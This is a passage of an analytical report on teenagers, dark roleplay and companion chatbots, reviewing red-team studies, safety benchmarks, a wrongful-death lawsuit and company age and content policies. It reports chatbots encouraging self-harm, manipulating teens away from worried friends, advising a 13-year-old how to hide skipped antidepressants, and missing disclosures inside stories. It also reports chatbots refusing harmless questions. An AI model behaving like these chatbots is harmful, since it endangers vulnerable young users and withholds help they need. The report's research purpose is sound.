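*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a three-week trial that compared Replika with word games, so one group had no chatbot. The trial found no overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships among its 183 participants. Four weeks after it ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming than Replika, which is some evidence against the view that companion chatbots are inherently addictive.

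*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), which reports a larger set of trials with 3,534 people, suggests that attachment can grow without much benefit. Researchers adjusted models internally to make them seek a relationship with the user more or less strongly. Over four weeks, the relationship-seeking models became less enjoyable, yet users showed more signs of attachment and more intention to seek AI companionship in future. Their psychosocial health did not discernibly improve.

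People can want more of something as they enjoy it less, so the fact that the teenager kept reinstalling the app isn't good evidence that it helps. But none of these studies was a trial of dark roleplay, and an adult chatting about gratitude is very different from a 14-year-old replaying a rejection.

### Researchers posing as teenagers

Other researchers have tested how chatbots reply to a teenager in trouble. These tests can reveal dangerous replies, but not how those replies affect real teenagers.

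Common Sense Media, a US non-profit, worked with Vasan's laboratory at Stanford to test Character.AI, Nomi and Replika. Researchers posing as teenagers easily drew the chatbots into conversations about sex, self-harm and violence. When testers mentioned that their real friends were worried about their chatbot use, the chatbots discouraged them from listening to those friends, according to Common Sense Media's *Social AI Companions*. Examples like these can't show how often chatbots respond this way.

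Researchers at ParentsTogether Action posed as five children aged 12 to 15 and told each chatbot character the child's age. They logged 669 harmful replies in 50 hours, or about one every five minutes. Of these, 296 involved grooming or sexual exploitation, 173 involved emotional manipulation, and 98 involved violence or self-harm. The rest involved mental health risks or hate speech.

That rate doesn't reflect typical use of the app, because the researchers dropped characters that gave only perfunctory replies, had longer conversations with the other 26, and sometimes raised sensitive subjects themselves. The count also mixes fiction with advice. In one example, a girl asked a swordsman from the anime *One Piece* if he would use his knives on parents who tried to separate them. His answer could pass for bravado in an adventure story. Another character told a 13-year-old how to hide from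 her parents that she wasn't taking her antidepressants, which would be dangerous advice even as part of a story.

Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues (2025), in *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns*, compared products more systematically. A researcher tested each of 25 popular chatbots by playing three teenagers: one with suicidal thoughts, one who had been sexually assaulted and one with a substance-use problem. Two paediatricians, who did not know which chatbot had produced each conversation, judged the replies fully appropriate in 25 of 30 conversations with general assistants, but in only 10 of 45 with companion chatbots. The companion chatbots referred the teenager to specific help in only five conversations. Each chatbot was tested only once on each scenario, so the results are weak evidence about any single product, but the gap between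 the two types is large.

### Tests on newer models

The gap was still there in 2026. In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) had a language model play six people in suicidal crisis, including a teenage boy and a teenage girl. The model held 960 conversations of 20 turns each with public versions of companion chatbots. A second model counted harmful behaviours in the chatbots' replies, such as validating harmful beliefs or drawing the user away from other people.

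| Product | Conversations with at least five instances of harmful behaviour |
|---|---|
| Character.AI, therapist character | 92.5% |
| Character.AI, bully character | 86.7% |
| Character.AI, best-friend character | 85.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |

The bully, the character most relevant to dark roleplay, did about as badly as the best friend and the therapist. On this evidence, a teenager in crisis would be no safer with a kind character than with a cruel one. Grok usually recognised the danger, with replies that matched the seriousness of the risk in 85% of conversations, but most of its conversations also contained repeated harmful behaviour.

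The exact percentages are less certain because Liao and colleagues don't report checking the second model's counts against human readings of the conversations, though six experts did review the definitions of harmful behaviour. Character.AI now bars under-18s from open-ended chat, so its results apply mainly to teenagers who sign up with a false age.

*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 current general models in 32,555 simulated conversations, using scenarios written by clinicians. Without special instructions, the models failed 43% of the applicable safety criteria on average, from 14% for GPT-6.1 Sol to 62% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. When the instructions said that the user was a teenager and explained how to respond, the average fell to 25%. A criterion counted as failed if the model failed it in any version of a scenario, so the rate for a single conversation would be lower.

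The instructions reduced failures involving emotional dependence from 54% to 15%. But the models failed to respond properly to indirect signs of suicide risk 52% of the time, with or without the instructions.

Mock and colleagues also examined the reasoning that some models write before they reply. Sometimes a model identified a risk but left out a step such as suggesting outside help, almost always because the teenager had already refused it. Many friends would do the same, but a friend might worry about it overnight and tell someone in the morning.

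### When a disclosure becomes a line in the story

Roleplay adds a problem that these tests mostly don't cover. Suppose the girl leaves the lunch table and types that she locks herself in a toilet cubicle and thinks nobody would notice if she never came back. The chatbot writes that the bell rings, the corridor empties and nobody comes looking for her. This continues a sad story quite well, but it is a terrible reply if the girl was talking about herself, because it confirms her fear that nobody would notice.

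When a teenager roleplays with a chatbot, her own thoughts and her character's reach the model in the same form. A therapist playing a character in the scene could stop and ask which she meant, and a friend might already know that she had eaten alone all week. The model's usual task is to continue the scene, and since despairing lines are normal in a tragedy, the text may not show that anything is wrong. But treating every sad line as an emergency would spoil the stories of users who only wanted some angst.

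In a similar case from the Common Sense Media tests, a researcher posing as a teenage girl told a companion chatbot that she was hearing voices, a possible symptom of serious illness, and thinking of going out into the woods. The chatbot treated this as the start of a story, replying that it sounded like an adventure and suggesting that they go together.

The personality of the character a chatbot plays can make its replies worse. Science News' *As teens in crisis turn to AI chatbots, simulated chats highlight risks* quotes a chatbot from Brewster's study that told a suicidal teenager to go ahead and expressed no interest in their life. The reply would suit a cold-hearted villain, so the chatbot may have given it because it was playing that kind of character.

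Nobody seems to have measured how often chatbots mistake disclosures for fiction. The SAFE-Teen results suggest it could be common, since the models often missed indirect warning signs even in ordinary conversation. For 30% of the warning signs that clinicians had flagged, the models mentioned the sign in their reasoning before the first reply but did not treat it as a risk. The figure could well be higher in roleplay, where almost any warning sign can be explained as part of the story.

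### The death of Sewell Setzer III

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. He had formed an intense bond with a Character.AI chatbot that played Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. His mother sued Character.AI and Google that October. She alleged that he became increasingly preoccupied with the character, and that the chatbot initiated abusive and sexual interactions with him.

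According to the complaint, he also told the character that he was thinking about suicide. In their last exchange, he spoke of coming home to her, and she urged him to. Within the story, those words could mean a lover returning to his queen, but someone who remembered what he had said before might have understood them differently. Even if the complaint describes the exchange accurately, it can't show what he would have done without the chatbot.

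Character.AI argued in court that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred the claims. A federal judge let most of the case go ahead in May 2025, without deciding whether the allegations were true. In January 2026, the two companies agreed in principle to settle this case and several others brought by families (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*). They did not disclose the terms, and the court filings contained no admission of liability. The claims about the chatbot's part in his death therefore remain allegations.

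### How often roleplay reaches this point

Most roleplay doesn't involve a crisis. A teenager who strikes a character with lightning for fun has no distress to disclose. Common Sense Media, which wants to keep under-18s off companion apps, found that 80% of teenage users spend more time with real friends than with AI companions. In the two-week study by Deng and colleagues, people with little depression, loneliness or anxiety remained fairly stable while using the chatbots and in the week after they stopped.

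Self-harm came up in fewer than one in 200 exchanges in that study. But the 102 adults had about 17,300 exchanges over one week of use, so as many as 86 could have involved self-harm. A few people probably accounted for most of these, and some of the exchanges may have been pure fiction.

Chatbots give bad replies in real conversations as well as in simulations. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined chats in which users had developed delusional beliefs. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or referred them to help 56% of the time, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm 10% of the time. The users weren't teenagers. The researchers also chose conversations that had already gone wrong, so the figures probably overstate the risk for an ordinary user.

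Julian De Freitas, who studies human-AI interaction at Harvard Business School, told Science News that there isn't enough data to say whether the average teenager is at risk or these cases are extreme exceptions. Even exceptions could involve many people. Character.AI reported more than 20 million monthly users in 2024, so if one in 10,000 disclosed suicidal thoughts during a story in a given month, that would be more than 2,000 people.

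## Which young users are at risk, and whether a system can tell

To protect the few users in crisis without spoiling everyone else's stories, a platform needs to know what makes users vulnerable and recognise it from what they type.

### What makes a user vulnerable

A user is vulnerable if something about her or her situation would make a dark scene harm her more, or help her less, than it would most people her age. Vulnerability is different from exposure. A boy who plays violent scenes every day may shrug them off, while a single scene could badly affect a girl who has been thinking about suicide. Much of the research on young chatbot users measures exposure, or who likes chatbots most, so it is weaker evidence about vulnerability than it may seem.

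Current suicidal thoughts are the clearest reason for caution, mainly because a mistake could be fatal. Research on *13 Reasons Why* and on stories of recovery suggests that such thoughts may also make people respond more strongly to stories, for better or worse. Suicidal thoughts are also common. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 government survey in which 20% of high-school students had considered attempting suicide and 9.5% had attempted it.

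Teenagers who are depressed and ruminate heavily are plausibly at risk, because someone who already goes over a rejection all day could use dark roleplay to go over it again. But the best evidence on chatbots mostly suggests that distress leads to use, rather than use to distress. Nagata, Hur and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, describe a study that followed Chinese adolescents over time. Anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, apparently because distressed teenagers wanted escape or company, but dependence didn't predict worse mental health. That counts against a simple version of the idea that roleplay entrenches distress, although the study covered AI use in general. The research they cite linking rumination to problematic chatbot use involved adults.

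Roleplaying an assault a week after it happened might disrupt a teenager's natural recovery. This is only a possibility, inferred from debriefing after trauma, which may have slowed recovery in a few badly affected adults but made no difference to young accident survivors.

There is more research on isolation, but nearly all of it is about who uses chatbots. Danish high-school students who had supportive conversations with chatbots were lonelier than those who didn't use them, but they may have been lonely before they started. Mathilde Cerioli, a scientist at the non-profit Everyone.AI, told a reporter that chatbots can push lonely teenagers "further down", according to The Star. The most convincing reason to worry is that if the girl from the lunch table has nobody to eat with, nobody will notice that she has stopped eating or tell her that her friends were wrong about her.

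### Which teenagers prefer a warmer chatbot

In *I am here for you*, Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) tested how a chatbot's style affects its appeal to children aged 11 to 15. They recruited 284 US parent-child pairs online. Each person read two short conversations, in random order, between a chatbot and a student whose classmates had ignored their ideas for a group project. GPT-4.5 wrote both conversations.

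In the relational version, the chatbot talked like a devoted friend: "But I care, and I'm always here to listen to you, anytime." In the transparent version, it pointed out that AI doesn't have feelings and described what many students experience. Both versions encouraged the student to talk to the group.

| | Preferred relational | Preferred transparent | Liked both equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teenagers | 67% | 14% | 19% |
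| Parents | 53% | 29% | 18% |

These percentages leave out people who were unsure or wanted neither chatbot, including 27 teenagers who wanted neither.

Teenagers rated the relational chatbot as more human-like (4.0 out of 5, against 3.3) and emotionally closer (3.6 against 2.8), and they trusted it more. They also rated it as more helpful (4.3 against 3.9), but this difference wasn't significant after Kim and colleagues adjusted for the teenagers' characteristics, so they conclude that the two chatbots seemed similarly helpful. However, the relational chatbot probably did seem more helpful, because the gap in helpfulness was wider than the gap in trust, which was significant.

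Compared with teenagers who preferred the transparent chatbot, those who preferred the relational one reported more stress and anxiety, and their parents reported worse family relationships. Teenagers who preferred the relational chatbot also got on less well with their peers than those who liked both equally. Parents' ratings of depression didn't clearly differ between the groups.

In Kim and colleagues' study, teenagers who preferred the relational chatbot had about average anxiety. They averaged 51 on a scale where the mean for young people is 50 and the standard deviation is 10. The 35 or so who preferred the transparent chatbot averaged 45. These scores suggest a milder pattern than the one Kim and colleagues describe, in which the relational style especially appeals to vulnerable adolescents. Perhaps the teenagers who don't mind being reminded that they are talking to a machine are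 unusually calm.

The participants only read about a group project, so the experiment can't show whether a warm style helps or harms anyone. But it suggests a difficulty for dark roleplay. A character who kept mentioning that it had no feelings would ruin the story, so roleplay tends to use the style that most teenagers trust more.

### Harms that teenagers report

Sameer Hinduja and Justin Patchin, who study cyberbullying, surveyed 3,466 US teenagers aged 13 to 17. According to Florida Atlantic University's *60% of U.S. Teens Have Tried AI Chatbots, 11.4% Use Them Daily*, the most common reason for using chatbots was entertainment, which 85% of users gave. About half had used them for emotional or mental-health support.

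Among users, 47% had experienced at least one of 13 kinds of harm. The university's summary also gives this as a share of all the teenagers surveyed, but Gallagher (2026), in *Setting Boundaries for AI Companions*, describes it as a share of users, which makes more sense. If so, about 28% of all the teenagers reported at least one harm. Among users, 32% said a chatbot had asked for personal information that made them uncomfortable, 23% had felt manipulated or pressured, and 13% to 15% had received messages promoting self-harm or suicide.

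Thirteen-year-olds reported several harms more often than older teenagers, including encouragement to hurt themselves. They weren't noticeably more likely to use chatbots, so greater use doesn't obviously explain the difference. Boys also reported many of the harms more often than girls, but they used chatbots more for every purpose in the survey, so they had more chances to encounter harm.

This is the best evidence for treating younger age as a risk. It shows that 13-year-olds encounter more harm, or notice and report more of it, but not that the same scene affects them more. In Kim's experiment, younger participants trusted the relational chatbot slightly more, but age made no clear difference to how human they found it. Some of the reported harms could also be part of a fictional roleplay. If a chatbot playing a mob boss orders a boy to rob a bank, the boy can truthfully report that a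 chatbot encouraged him to break the law.

### Advice that few people hear about

In November 2025, McBain and colleagues asked 1,009 people aged 12 to 21 from a nationally representative US panel whether they had ever sought advice from a chatbot when they felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed. After weighting, 19.2% had, up from 13.1% in a similar survey a year earlier. Over 40% of these users did so at least once a month, and 92% found the advice at least somewhat helpful.

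Of the respondents who had sought such advice, 63.3% had told nobody, 28% had told a friend, and only 16% had told a trusted adult such as a parent, teacher or doctor. This group had fewer than 200 people, so these figures could be off by several points. It is also unclear how many were keeping a secret, because people don't usually mention that they looked something up online, and the survey had no comparable figure for advice from friends.

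Still, parents and doctors can't respond to something they don't know about. Young people who had recently discussed their mental health with a doctor were more likely than others to ask a chatbot for advice too, and no more likely to tell anyone about it. The survey was about advice rather than roleplay, but a teenager who doesn't mention asking a chatbot about stress seems unlikely to mention playing a girl whom everyone hates.

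### Why an average can mislead

Suppose that 100 teenagers play the same scene. On a ten-point scale, distress falls by 1 point for 90 of them and rises by 5 points for the other ten. On average, distress falls by 0.4 points. A researcher who reported only the average would describe a small benefit and miss that one teenager in ten became much more distressed.

Research on media has found similarly mixed responses. Among *13 Reasons Why* viewers with a history of suicidal thoughts, some said the thoughts had decreased after watching and others said they had increased. Averages can also hide differences between groups. Nagata and colleagues cite a study in which using AI for emotional support was associated with greater loneliness among young men but not among young women.

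Finding out who will be harmed is much harder than calculating the average effect. A girl who feels worse after one scene may just have had a bad day, so researchers would need to measure her mood after many scenes, and on days without any. Zuromski and colleagues propose asking high-risk adolescents several times a day about their mood, their suicidal thoughts and whom they have turned to for support, then comparing the answers with their chat transcripts. They also want samples large enough to show whether other support, a parent's involvement or the type of chatbot changes the effect.

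An ordinary trial would probably be too small to measure effects on teenagers at acute risk. If 5% of the 400 teenagers in the invented quarrel experiment were at acute risk, each group would include about ten of them, too few to detect any but a very large effect. Many studies, including Foa's and Deng's, exclude the most troubled people. There are good ethical reasons for this, but it means that reassuring averages come mostly from people at lower risk.

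### Estimating a user's age

Since teenagers can enter a false date of birth, some platforms also try to estimate users' ages. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) describes a model that combines the user's stated age with signals such as how long the account has existed, when the user is active and how they use ChatGPT over time. If the estimate is uncertain, ChatGPT applies the restrictions for teenagers, which reduce violent roleplay and other sensitive content. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adults misclassified as teenagers can correct the mistake with a selfie or identity document, depending on the country.

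This kind of estimate works less well for people who rarely log in, because they leave less activity to analyse. Character.AI's head of safety engineering said the company's model focuses on active accounts. Quentin and his friends could still get into the app after the ban on under-18s, but by then they hardly used it. A teenager who opens the app only on her worst evenings could go undetected for the same reason.

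The Decoder, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported in March 2026 that OpenAI's system had mistaken minors for adults in about 12% of cases. At that rate, it would misclassify about 12 million of the roughly 100 million users under 18 each week, though the error rate may have changed since.

Even a perfect age check would reveal very little about a user's vulnerability. It would group Quentin with the girl at the lunch table, and a suicidal 19-year-old with every other adult.

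### Telling distress from fiction

Chatbots have become better at responding when a young person says outright that she wants to die. Zuromski and colleagues found that chatbots do worse when the signs are indirect or spread over several messages, which is how teenagers often talk. In one of the studies they review, a researcher posing as a teenage girl said she wanted to "join her AI friends in eternity", and 30% of the chatbots supported the idea. Other chatbots refused to answer harmless questions such as "What is suicide?"

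Roleplay makes both false alarms and missed disclosures more likely. Filters flag a fictional punch or dragon attack, as teenagers on Discord complained, and can miss a real disclosure because it reads like part of the story. A more sensitive detector would catch more disclosures but also interrupt more harmless stories. Tracking a user's conversations over weeks might help, since a character who becomes steadily more hopeless is more worrying than one who is hopeless for an evening, but it would mean analysing more of a teenager's private writing. Zuromski and colleagues found almost no research on how well consumer chatbots detect suicide risk in live conversations.

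Detecting a problem also helps only if it leads to action. For the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published in October 2026, testers set up more than a dozen new accounts linked to parents' accounts. They explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating, and the parents' accounts received no alerts. The test can't show whether ChatGPT failed to recognise the danger or recognised it and didn't send an alert.

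People don't always agree on what to look for, either. In *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations*, McBain, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 620,699 ChatGPT conversations. They found that 4.9% touched on mental health, but only 0.21% involved real people explicitly seeking help with a psychological problem. A short story about a suicidal knight could fall under the broader definition but not the narrower one.

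On 370 conversations that two people had also labelled, the classifier found 87% of those about mental health and correctly passed over 95% of the rest. Yet only 67% of the conversations it flagged were about mental health, because most of the 370 were about something else and it wrongly flagged 5% of those.

### 950 false alarms

In an invented example, a platform has 10,000 young users, 5% of whom are at acute risk of harming themselves. Its detector correctly classifies 90% of the users at risk and 90% of the others.

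| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At acute risk | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Not at acute risk | 950 | 8,550 | 9,500 |
| Total | 1,400 | 8,600 | 10,000 |

Only 450 of the 1,400 flagged users, or 32%, are at risk. If 0.5% of users were at risk instead of 5%, the detector would flag 45 users who are at risk and 995 who are not, so about 4% of its flags would be correct.

The false alarms would also fall mostly on users who like dark fiction. A fan of angsty stories might trigger the detector every week, whereas a user who asks for help with algebra is unlikely to trigger it. For dark roleplayers, the detector could be wrong far more often than the overall 10%.

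Suppose that when a user is flagged, the chatbot briefly breaks character, gently asks whether the last part was about the user or only the story, and offers to carry on. For most of the 950 flagged users who are not at risk, this would be a few seconds' annoyance. The answers would also help the platform decide which flags to keep. If they again sorted 90% of each group correctly, 405 users at risk and 95 others would still be flagged, so the second flag would be right 81% of the time. In practice it would be less accurate, because a girl who has hidden her distress in a story may well reply that it is just a story.

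A lockout, which stops the user from continuing, needs much stronger justification. It takes a harmless story away from 950 people and also cuts off 450 people at risk, perhaps at midnight, when nobody else is awake. Some of those at risk might wake a parent, while others might move to an app with fewer safeguards or learn which words to avoid. Since there are 2.1 false alarms for every correct one, the lockout does more good than harm only if it helps the average user at risk more than twice as much as it harms the average user who isn't.

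If lockouts prevented even a few suicides, they would easily pass that test. But there is no good evidence that they do, and research on a milder response, suggesting a crisis line, isn't encouraging. Zuromski and colleagues cite interviews with adults who had used chatbots in a crisis. None reported calling a crisis line after the chatbot suggested one, and some found the suggestion distressing. Schleider and Morris (2026), in *Debate*, argue that refusals and crisis referrals may protect developers while failing to meet adolescents' immediate needs. They would rather have chatbots help adolescents reach support that has been shown to work.

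Neither the check-in nor the lockout would reach the 50 at-risk users the detector missed, and those may well be the users whose distress reads most like fiction.

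## Refuse, restrict or take part

A company that can't reliably tell a distressed teenager from one who likes sad stories still has to decide how its chatbot should respond to both. The chatbot can refuse dark roleplay with under-18s, restrict it by setting conditions, or take part as it would with adults. Since late 2025, several large companies have moved towards refusal. Their rules are mostly based on how violent or romantic a scene is, which is a poor guide to whether it will entrench distress.

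### Character.AI after the ban

Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s, and limited them to two hours of it a day until the ban took effect in November. The company called its steps "more conservative than our peers", according to Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. It offered Stories in place of chat, in which users pick characters and a genre, then steer the plot by choosing between options.

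Stories would give the girl at the lunch table less control over the scene. It might offer her the option of taking her tray and sitting somewhere else, which could help if she would never have thought to write that herself. But she could ask her friends what she did wrong only if that option appeared, and the teenager whose cursed spirit filled three books would lose most of the writing. There seems to be no published study of whether Stories suits young users better than chat did, or of where the teenagers who still wanted to chat went.

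Character.ai filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). This US procedure lets a business keep running while it reorganises or sells itself. In CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*, the chief executive blames "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds". That could cover lawsuits from families as well as lost users, so the bankruptcy doesn't show that a roleplay company needs teenage users to survive.

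Character.AI planned to sell users' chat histories along with the platform. The chats came from more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (2026). Some chats were about self-harm or suicidal thoughts, and the data included risk scores the company had given to users it flagged. Attorneys general from 41 states and Washington, DC, objected in court.

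On 2 December, the company named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the winning bidder for the platform, with an offer of more than $32 million in cash and other consideration. Disney won certain legal claims and a licence to some of the company's intellectual property for $20 million. No under-18 accounts or data will go to the new owner, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The sale still needs court approval. A hearing is due on 7 and 8 December, and the sale is expected to close around the end of the month.

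Under those terms, teenagers who gave their real ages would lose their characters when the platform is sold. The buyer would presumably receive the chats of teenagers who posed as adults, along with everyone else's.

### OpenAI's rules for teenagers

In September 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on the company's blog that OpenAI would train ChatGPT not to discuss suicide or self-harm with teenagers, even in creative writing. But he thought adults should be able to get help with a story that depicts a suicide.

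That December, OpenAI updated its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, with principles for users aged 13 to 17. *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) lists four commitments: put teenagers' safety first even when it conflicts with other goals, encourage offline relationships and support, treat teenagers neither as small children nor as adults, and be transparent. Fox News reported that the limits on roleplay and other risky content apply even when a teenager presents a request as fictional, historical or educational.

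OpenAI revised the Model Spec again on 18 August 2026 to clarify how its models should relate to teenagers, according to its *Model Release Notes*. The same day, it launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections and study features for accounts that it knows or believes belong to teenagers. The Youth AI Safety Institute quotes the revised rules, under which the model shouldn't enable "first-person sexual or violent roleplay" with under-18s, even if it isn't graphic. The model also shouldn't suggest that it has feelings for a teenager, is conscious or has a body.

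Taken literally, these rules stop a 13-year-old from punching a fictional mafia boss but allow the lunch-table scene, which contains no violence, sex or romance. The three friends in that scene have feelings and bodies, but the rules on feelings and bodies seem to concern what ChatGPT implies about itself. But the evidence about rumination suggests that replaying a real rejection every night is more worrying than fighting a mafia boss in a story.

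OpenAI's reasoning fits its limits on romantic roleplay better than its limits on violent roleplay. Fortune (2026) quotes Allison Mishkin, OpenAI's head of child development, saying that the company looked for cues that might lead a teenager to form a relationship with the model. A declaration of love is clearly more of a cue of this kind than a sword fight, which isn't one.

It is less clear how OpenAI now intends to treat self-harm in teenagers' own stories. Its *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) lists self-harm among the higher-risk areas and says the protections should preserve teenagers' ability to create, but it doesn't repeat Altman's statement about creative writing. The ban on first-person roleplay doesn't rule out a third-person story about self-harm, though the limits on self-harm content may.

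The rules also don't always work. The Youth AI Safety Institute ran more than 4,000 prompts before and after the August launch. ChatGPT refused explicit sexual roleplay, but in the new teen mode it failed to make more than one in four of the crisis referrals the testers thought necessary. Accounts that testers registered as adults never switched to the teen version over many days of use, even when a tester claimed to be 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged the claim. The institute takes funding from some of the companies whose products it tests, though it says they have no control over its findings.

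### Other companies and the law

OpenAI has also tried to spread its approach to other developers through free written policies that a safety model can use to classify messages, including one on romantic or violent roleplay (*Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens*, 2026). Everyone.AI has added a policy on exclusivity and overreliance, which may be more useful for dark roleplay because it covers how the chatbot treats the user as well as the subject of the scene.

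Other large developers exclude adolescents. Meta announced in January 2026 that it would pause teenagers' access to its AI characters while it built a new version. Anthropic's consumer terms require users of its chatbot Claude to be at least 18.

Specialist roleplay services offer much more freedom. JanitorAI permits written gore and extreme violence in fiction, with tags and warnings, as long as it doesn't depict real cases, victims or perpetrators. Latitude grades content in its text adventure game, AI Dungeon, by intensity. According to its *Playing AI Dungeon*, a level comparable to an R-rated film includes serious blood and death but not gore that the story glamorises.

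California's Senate Bill 243, in force since 1 January 2026, requires companion chatbot companies to have a protocol for preventing content about suicide or self-harm and referring users who express such thoughts to crisis services. When a company knows that a user is a minor, it must tell the user that the chatbot is an AI and remind them at least every three hours to take a break. It must also take reasonable steps to prevent the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or encouraging sexual conduct. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

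New York's law on AI companions took effect on 5 November 2025 and applies to users of all ages. Companies must make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and refer the user to a crisis service. They must also tell users they aren't talking to a human, at the start and at least every three hours in a continuing conversation.

Neither law forbids a chatbot from playing a killer or a bully with a 14-year-old. A strict reading of the California law might cover a suicidal character in a story, but courts would have to settle that. The reminders would come too late for most scenes. If each replay of the lunch table took ten minutes, the girl could finish 18 before a reminder appeared. More chatbot laws take effect in several states on 1 January 2027, according to AiSeek's news summary *42 state AGs move to block sale* (2026).

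### The case for refusing

The argument for refusal depends on three claims: replaying a painful scene without a plan doesn't bring recovery, a chatbot can't provide the plan, and a teenager it turns away is no worse off. If all three are true, refusal prevents some harm and the teenager loses nothing.

The claim about replaying is plausible when a teenager keeps going back to a real event and nothing in the scene changes. Debriefing after a trauma didn't prevent PTSD, and dwelling on problems with friends is associated with slightly more depression. But adolescents who wrote about painful experiences on their own did slightly better than control groups, so unguided retelling can sometimes help. Many teenagers also play dark scenes for fun, and as with horror films, failing to treat depression isn't a reason to ban them.

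Chatbots may be able to provide structure. Therabot's results with adults were promising, and another chatbot guided people through a fixed procedure. But nobody has shown that a chatbot can judge when and how to change a painful scene with a teenager. Companies therefore shouldn't present dark roleplay as therapy, though the lack of evidence doesn't show that it is harmful as a pastime.

The claim that refusal leaves the teenager no worse off is the weakest, because it depends on what she does next. She might go to bed, ring a friend or lose interest, as Langdon did after months without a tablet. But Character.AI's ban didn't keep Quentin's friends out, and she might instead enter a false date of birth or look for a service with fewer rules.

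Tests by Liao and colleagues suggest roughly how much this could matter. GPT-5.5 repeatedly behaved harmfully in 16.7% of simulated crisis conversations, and Character.AI's bully did so in 86.7%. At those rates, if 1,000 teenagers in crisis talked to GPT-5.5, about 167 would have a conversation with repeated harmful behaviour. About the same number would if GPT-5.5 refused them all and 193 went to something like the bully instead. By this measure, refusal would do more harm than good if more than about one in five of them moved.

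That is only an illustration, because GPT-5.5 wasn't playing a villain and nobody knows how many teenagers would switch chatbots. But a company with a relatively careful chatbot has more reason to worry about sending teenagers elsewhere than a company with a dangerous one. Refusal would almost certainly be an improvement for a chatbot as bad as the bully.

Refusal can also take away creative work. Quentin thought chatbots had improved his writing. A teenager can still write stories without a chatbot, and may learn more that way, but some will have started writing only because a character answered.

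Finally, a refusal can feel like rejection. The girl types that her friends won't let her sit with them, and the chatbot replies that it can't continue this conversation. Nobody seems to have tested how teenagers react to such replies. If a chatbot must refuse, it would be kinder to stop the roleplay but keep talking to her, first asking whether something like this happened at school.

A practical advantage of refusal is that a company can test fairly easily whether its chatbot refuses to play a killer, while it's much harder to test whether the chatbot handled a thousand sad stories well. A company may also feel more responsible for harm its own chatbot does than for harm on another service. That is reasonable as far as liability goes, but if the aim is to protect teenagers, the company has to consider where they go after its chatbot refuses.

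### The case for taking part

The argument for taking part also rests on three claims: that dark roleplay brings relief, that fiction gives distance from distress, and that a chatbot in the story can detect when something is wrong.

Some teenagers report relief, which matters even if it lasts only an evening. But a puzzle game might provide as much relief, and relief can also bring the girl back to the same scene the next night, so it's a weak reason to let a chatbot play her three friends indefinitely.

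Invented stories give a user more emotional distance than scenes from life, so distance is a stronger reason to allow them. Owen may be able to think more calmly about being left out when it happens to the squire Wat, but a character with Callum's name and Callum's words gives him little distance. A company could therefore reasonably be stricter about characters who stand in for people the user knows than about monsters and gangsters. OpenAI's rule on violent roleplay does not make this distinction.

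The chance to notice trouble could be the most valuable benefit. In the survey by McBain and colleagues, most of the young people who had asked a chatbot for advice about their feelings had told nobody, so some disclosures may reach only a chatbot. But the chatbot has to recognise them and respond, and in the SAFE-Teen tests models often failed to do so when the signs were indirect, as they usually would be in a story.

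A company that monitors teenagers for signs of trouble also collects sensitive information about them. Character.AI's risk scores became part of the data in its proposed sale. A teenager might reasonably tell a chatbot less if she knew a company could pass on her story and its guess about her state of mind. The company's promise to look out for her would mean much more if it deleted the data it didn't need.

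The case for taking part is therefore strongest when the fiction is far removed from the teenager's own life and the service responds well to signs of danger. Few existing services clearly meet both conditions.

### Conditions for taking part

A company could allow dark roleplay but control the features that seem most likely to do harm. No published trial has tested any of the conditions below with teenagers playing dark scenes, but the evidence for them varies a good deal.

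| Condition | Nearest evidence | Tested? |
|---|---|---|
| Third-person narration | An observer's view of one's own anger reduced it in five of six studies | With memories, not in roleplay |
| Scenes that move towards an ending | Imagery rescripting and AVATAR therapy | Only within whole treatments |
| Breaking character to check on the user | Therapists paused virtual-reality sessions to speak to patients | Not separately |
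| Time limits | Adults who used ChatGPT longer became lonelier, but they chose how long to use it | Untested |
| No method detail | Suicides by the reported method rose by 30% after extensive news coverage | Studied in news, not in roleplay |
| No character that rewards self-harm | Some harmful portrayals of suicide preceded a rise in deaths | Untested |
| A route to a trusted person | Expert guidelines, and a recovery video that made teenagers more willing to seek help | Not in roleplay |

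With third-person narration, the girl would write that Mara carries her tray to the table, and the chatbot would reply as a narrator rather than as the friends. This has few drawbacks and seems to fit OpenAI's current rule. But a new name and pronoun may not help much by themselves, so the chatbot could suggest changing more of the details, as Owen does with Wat.

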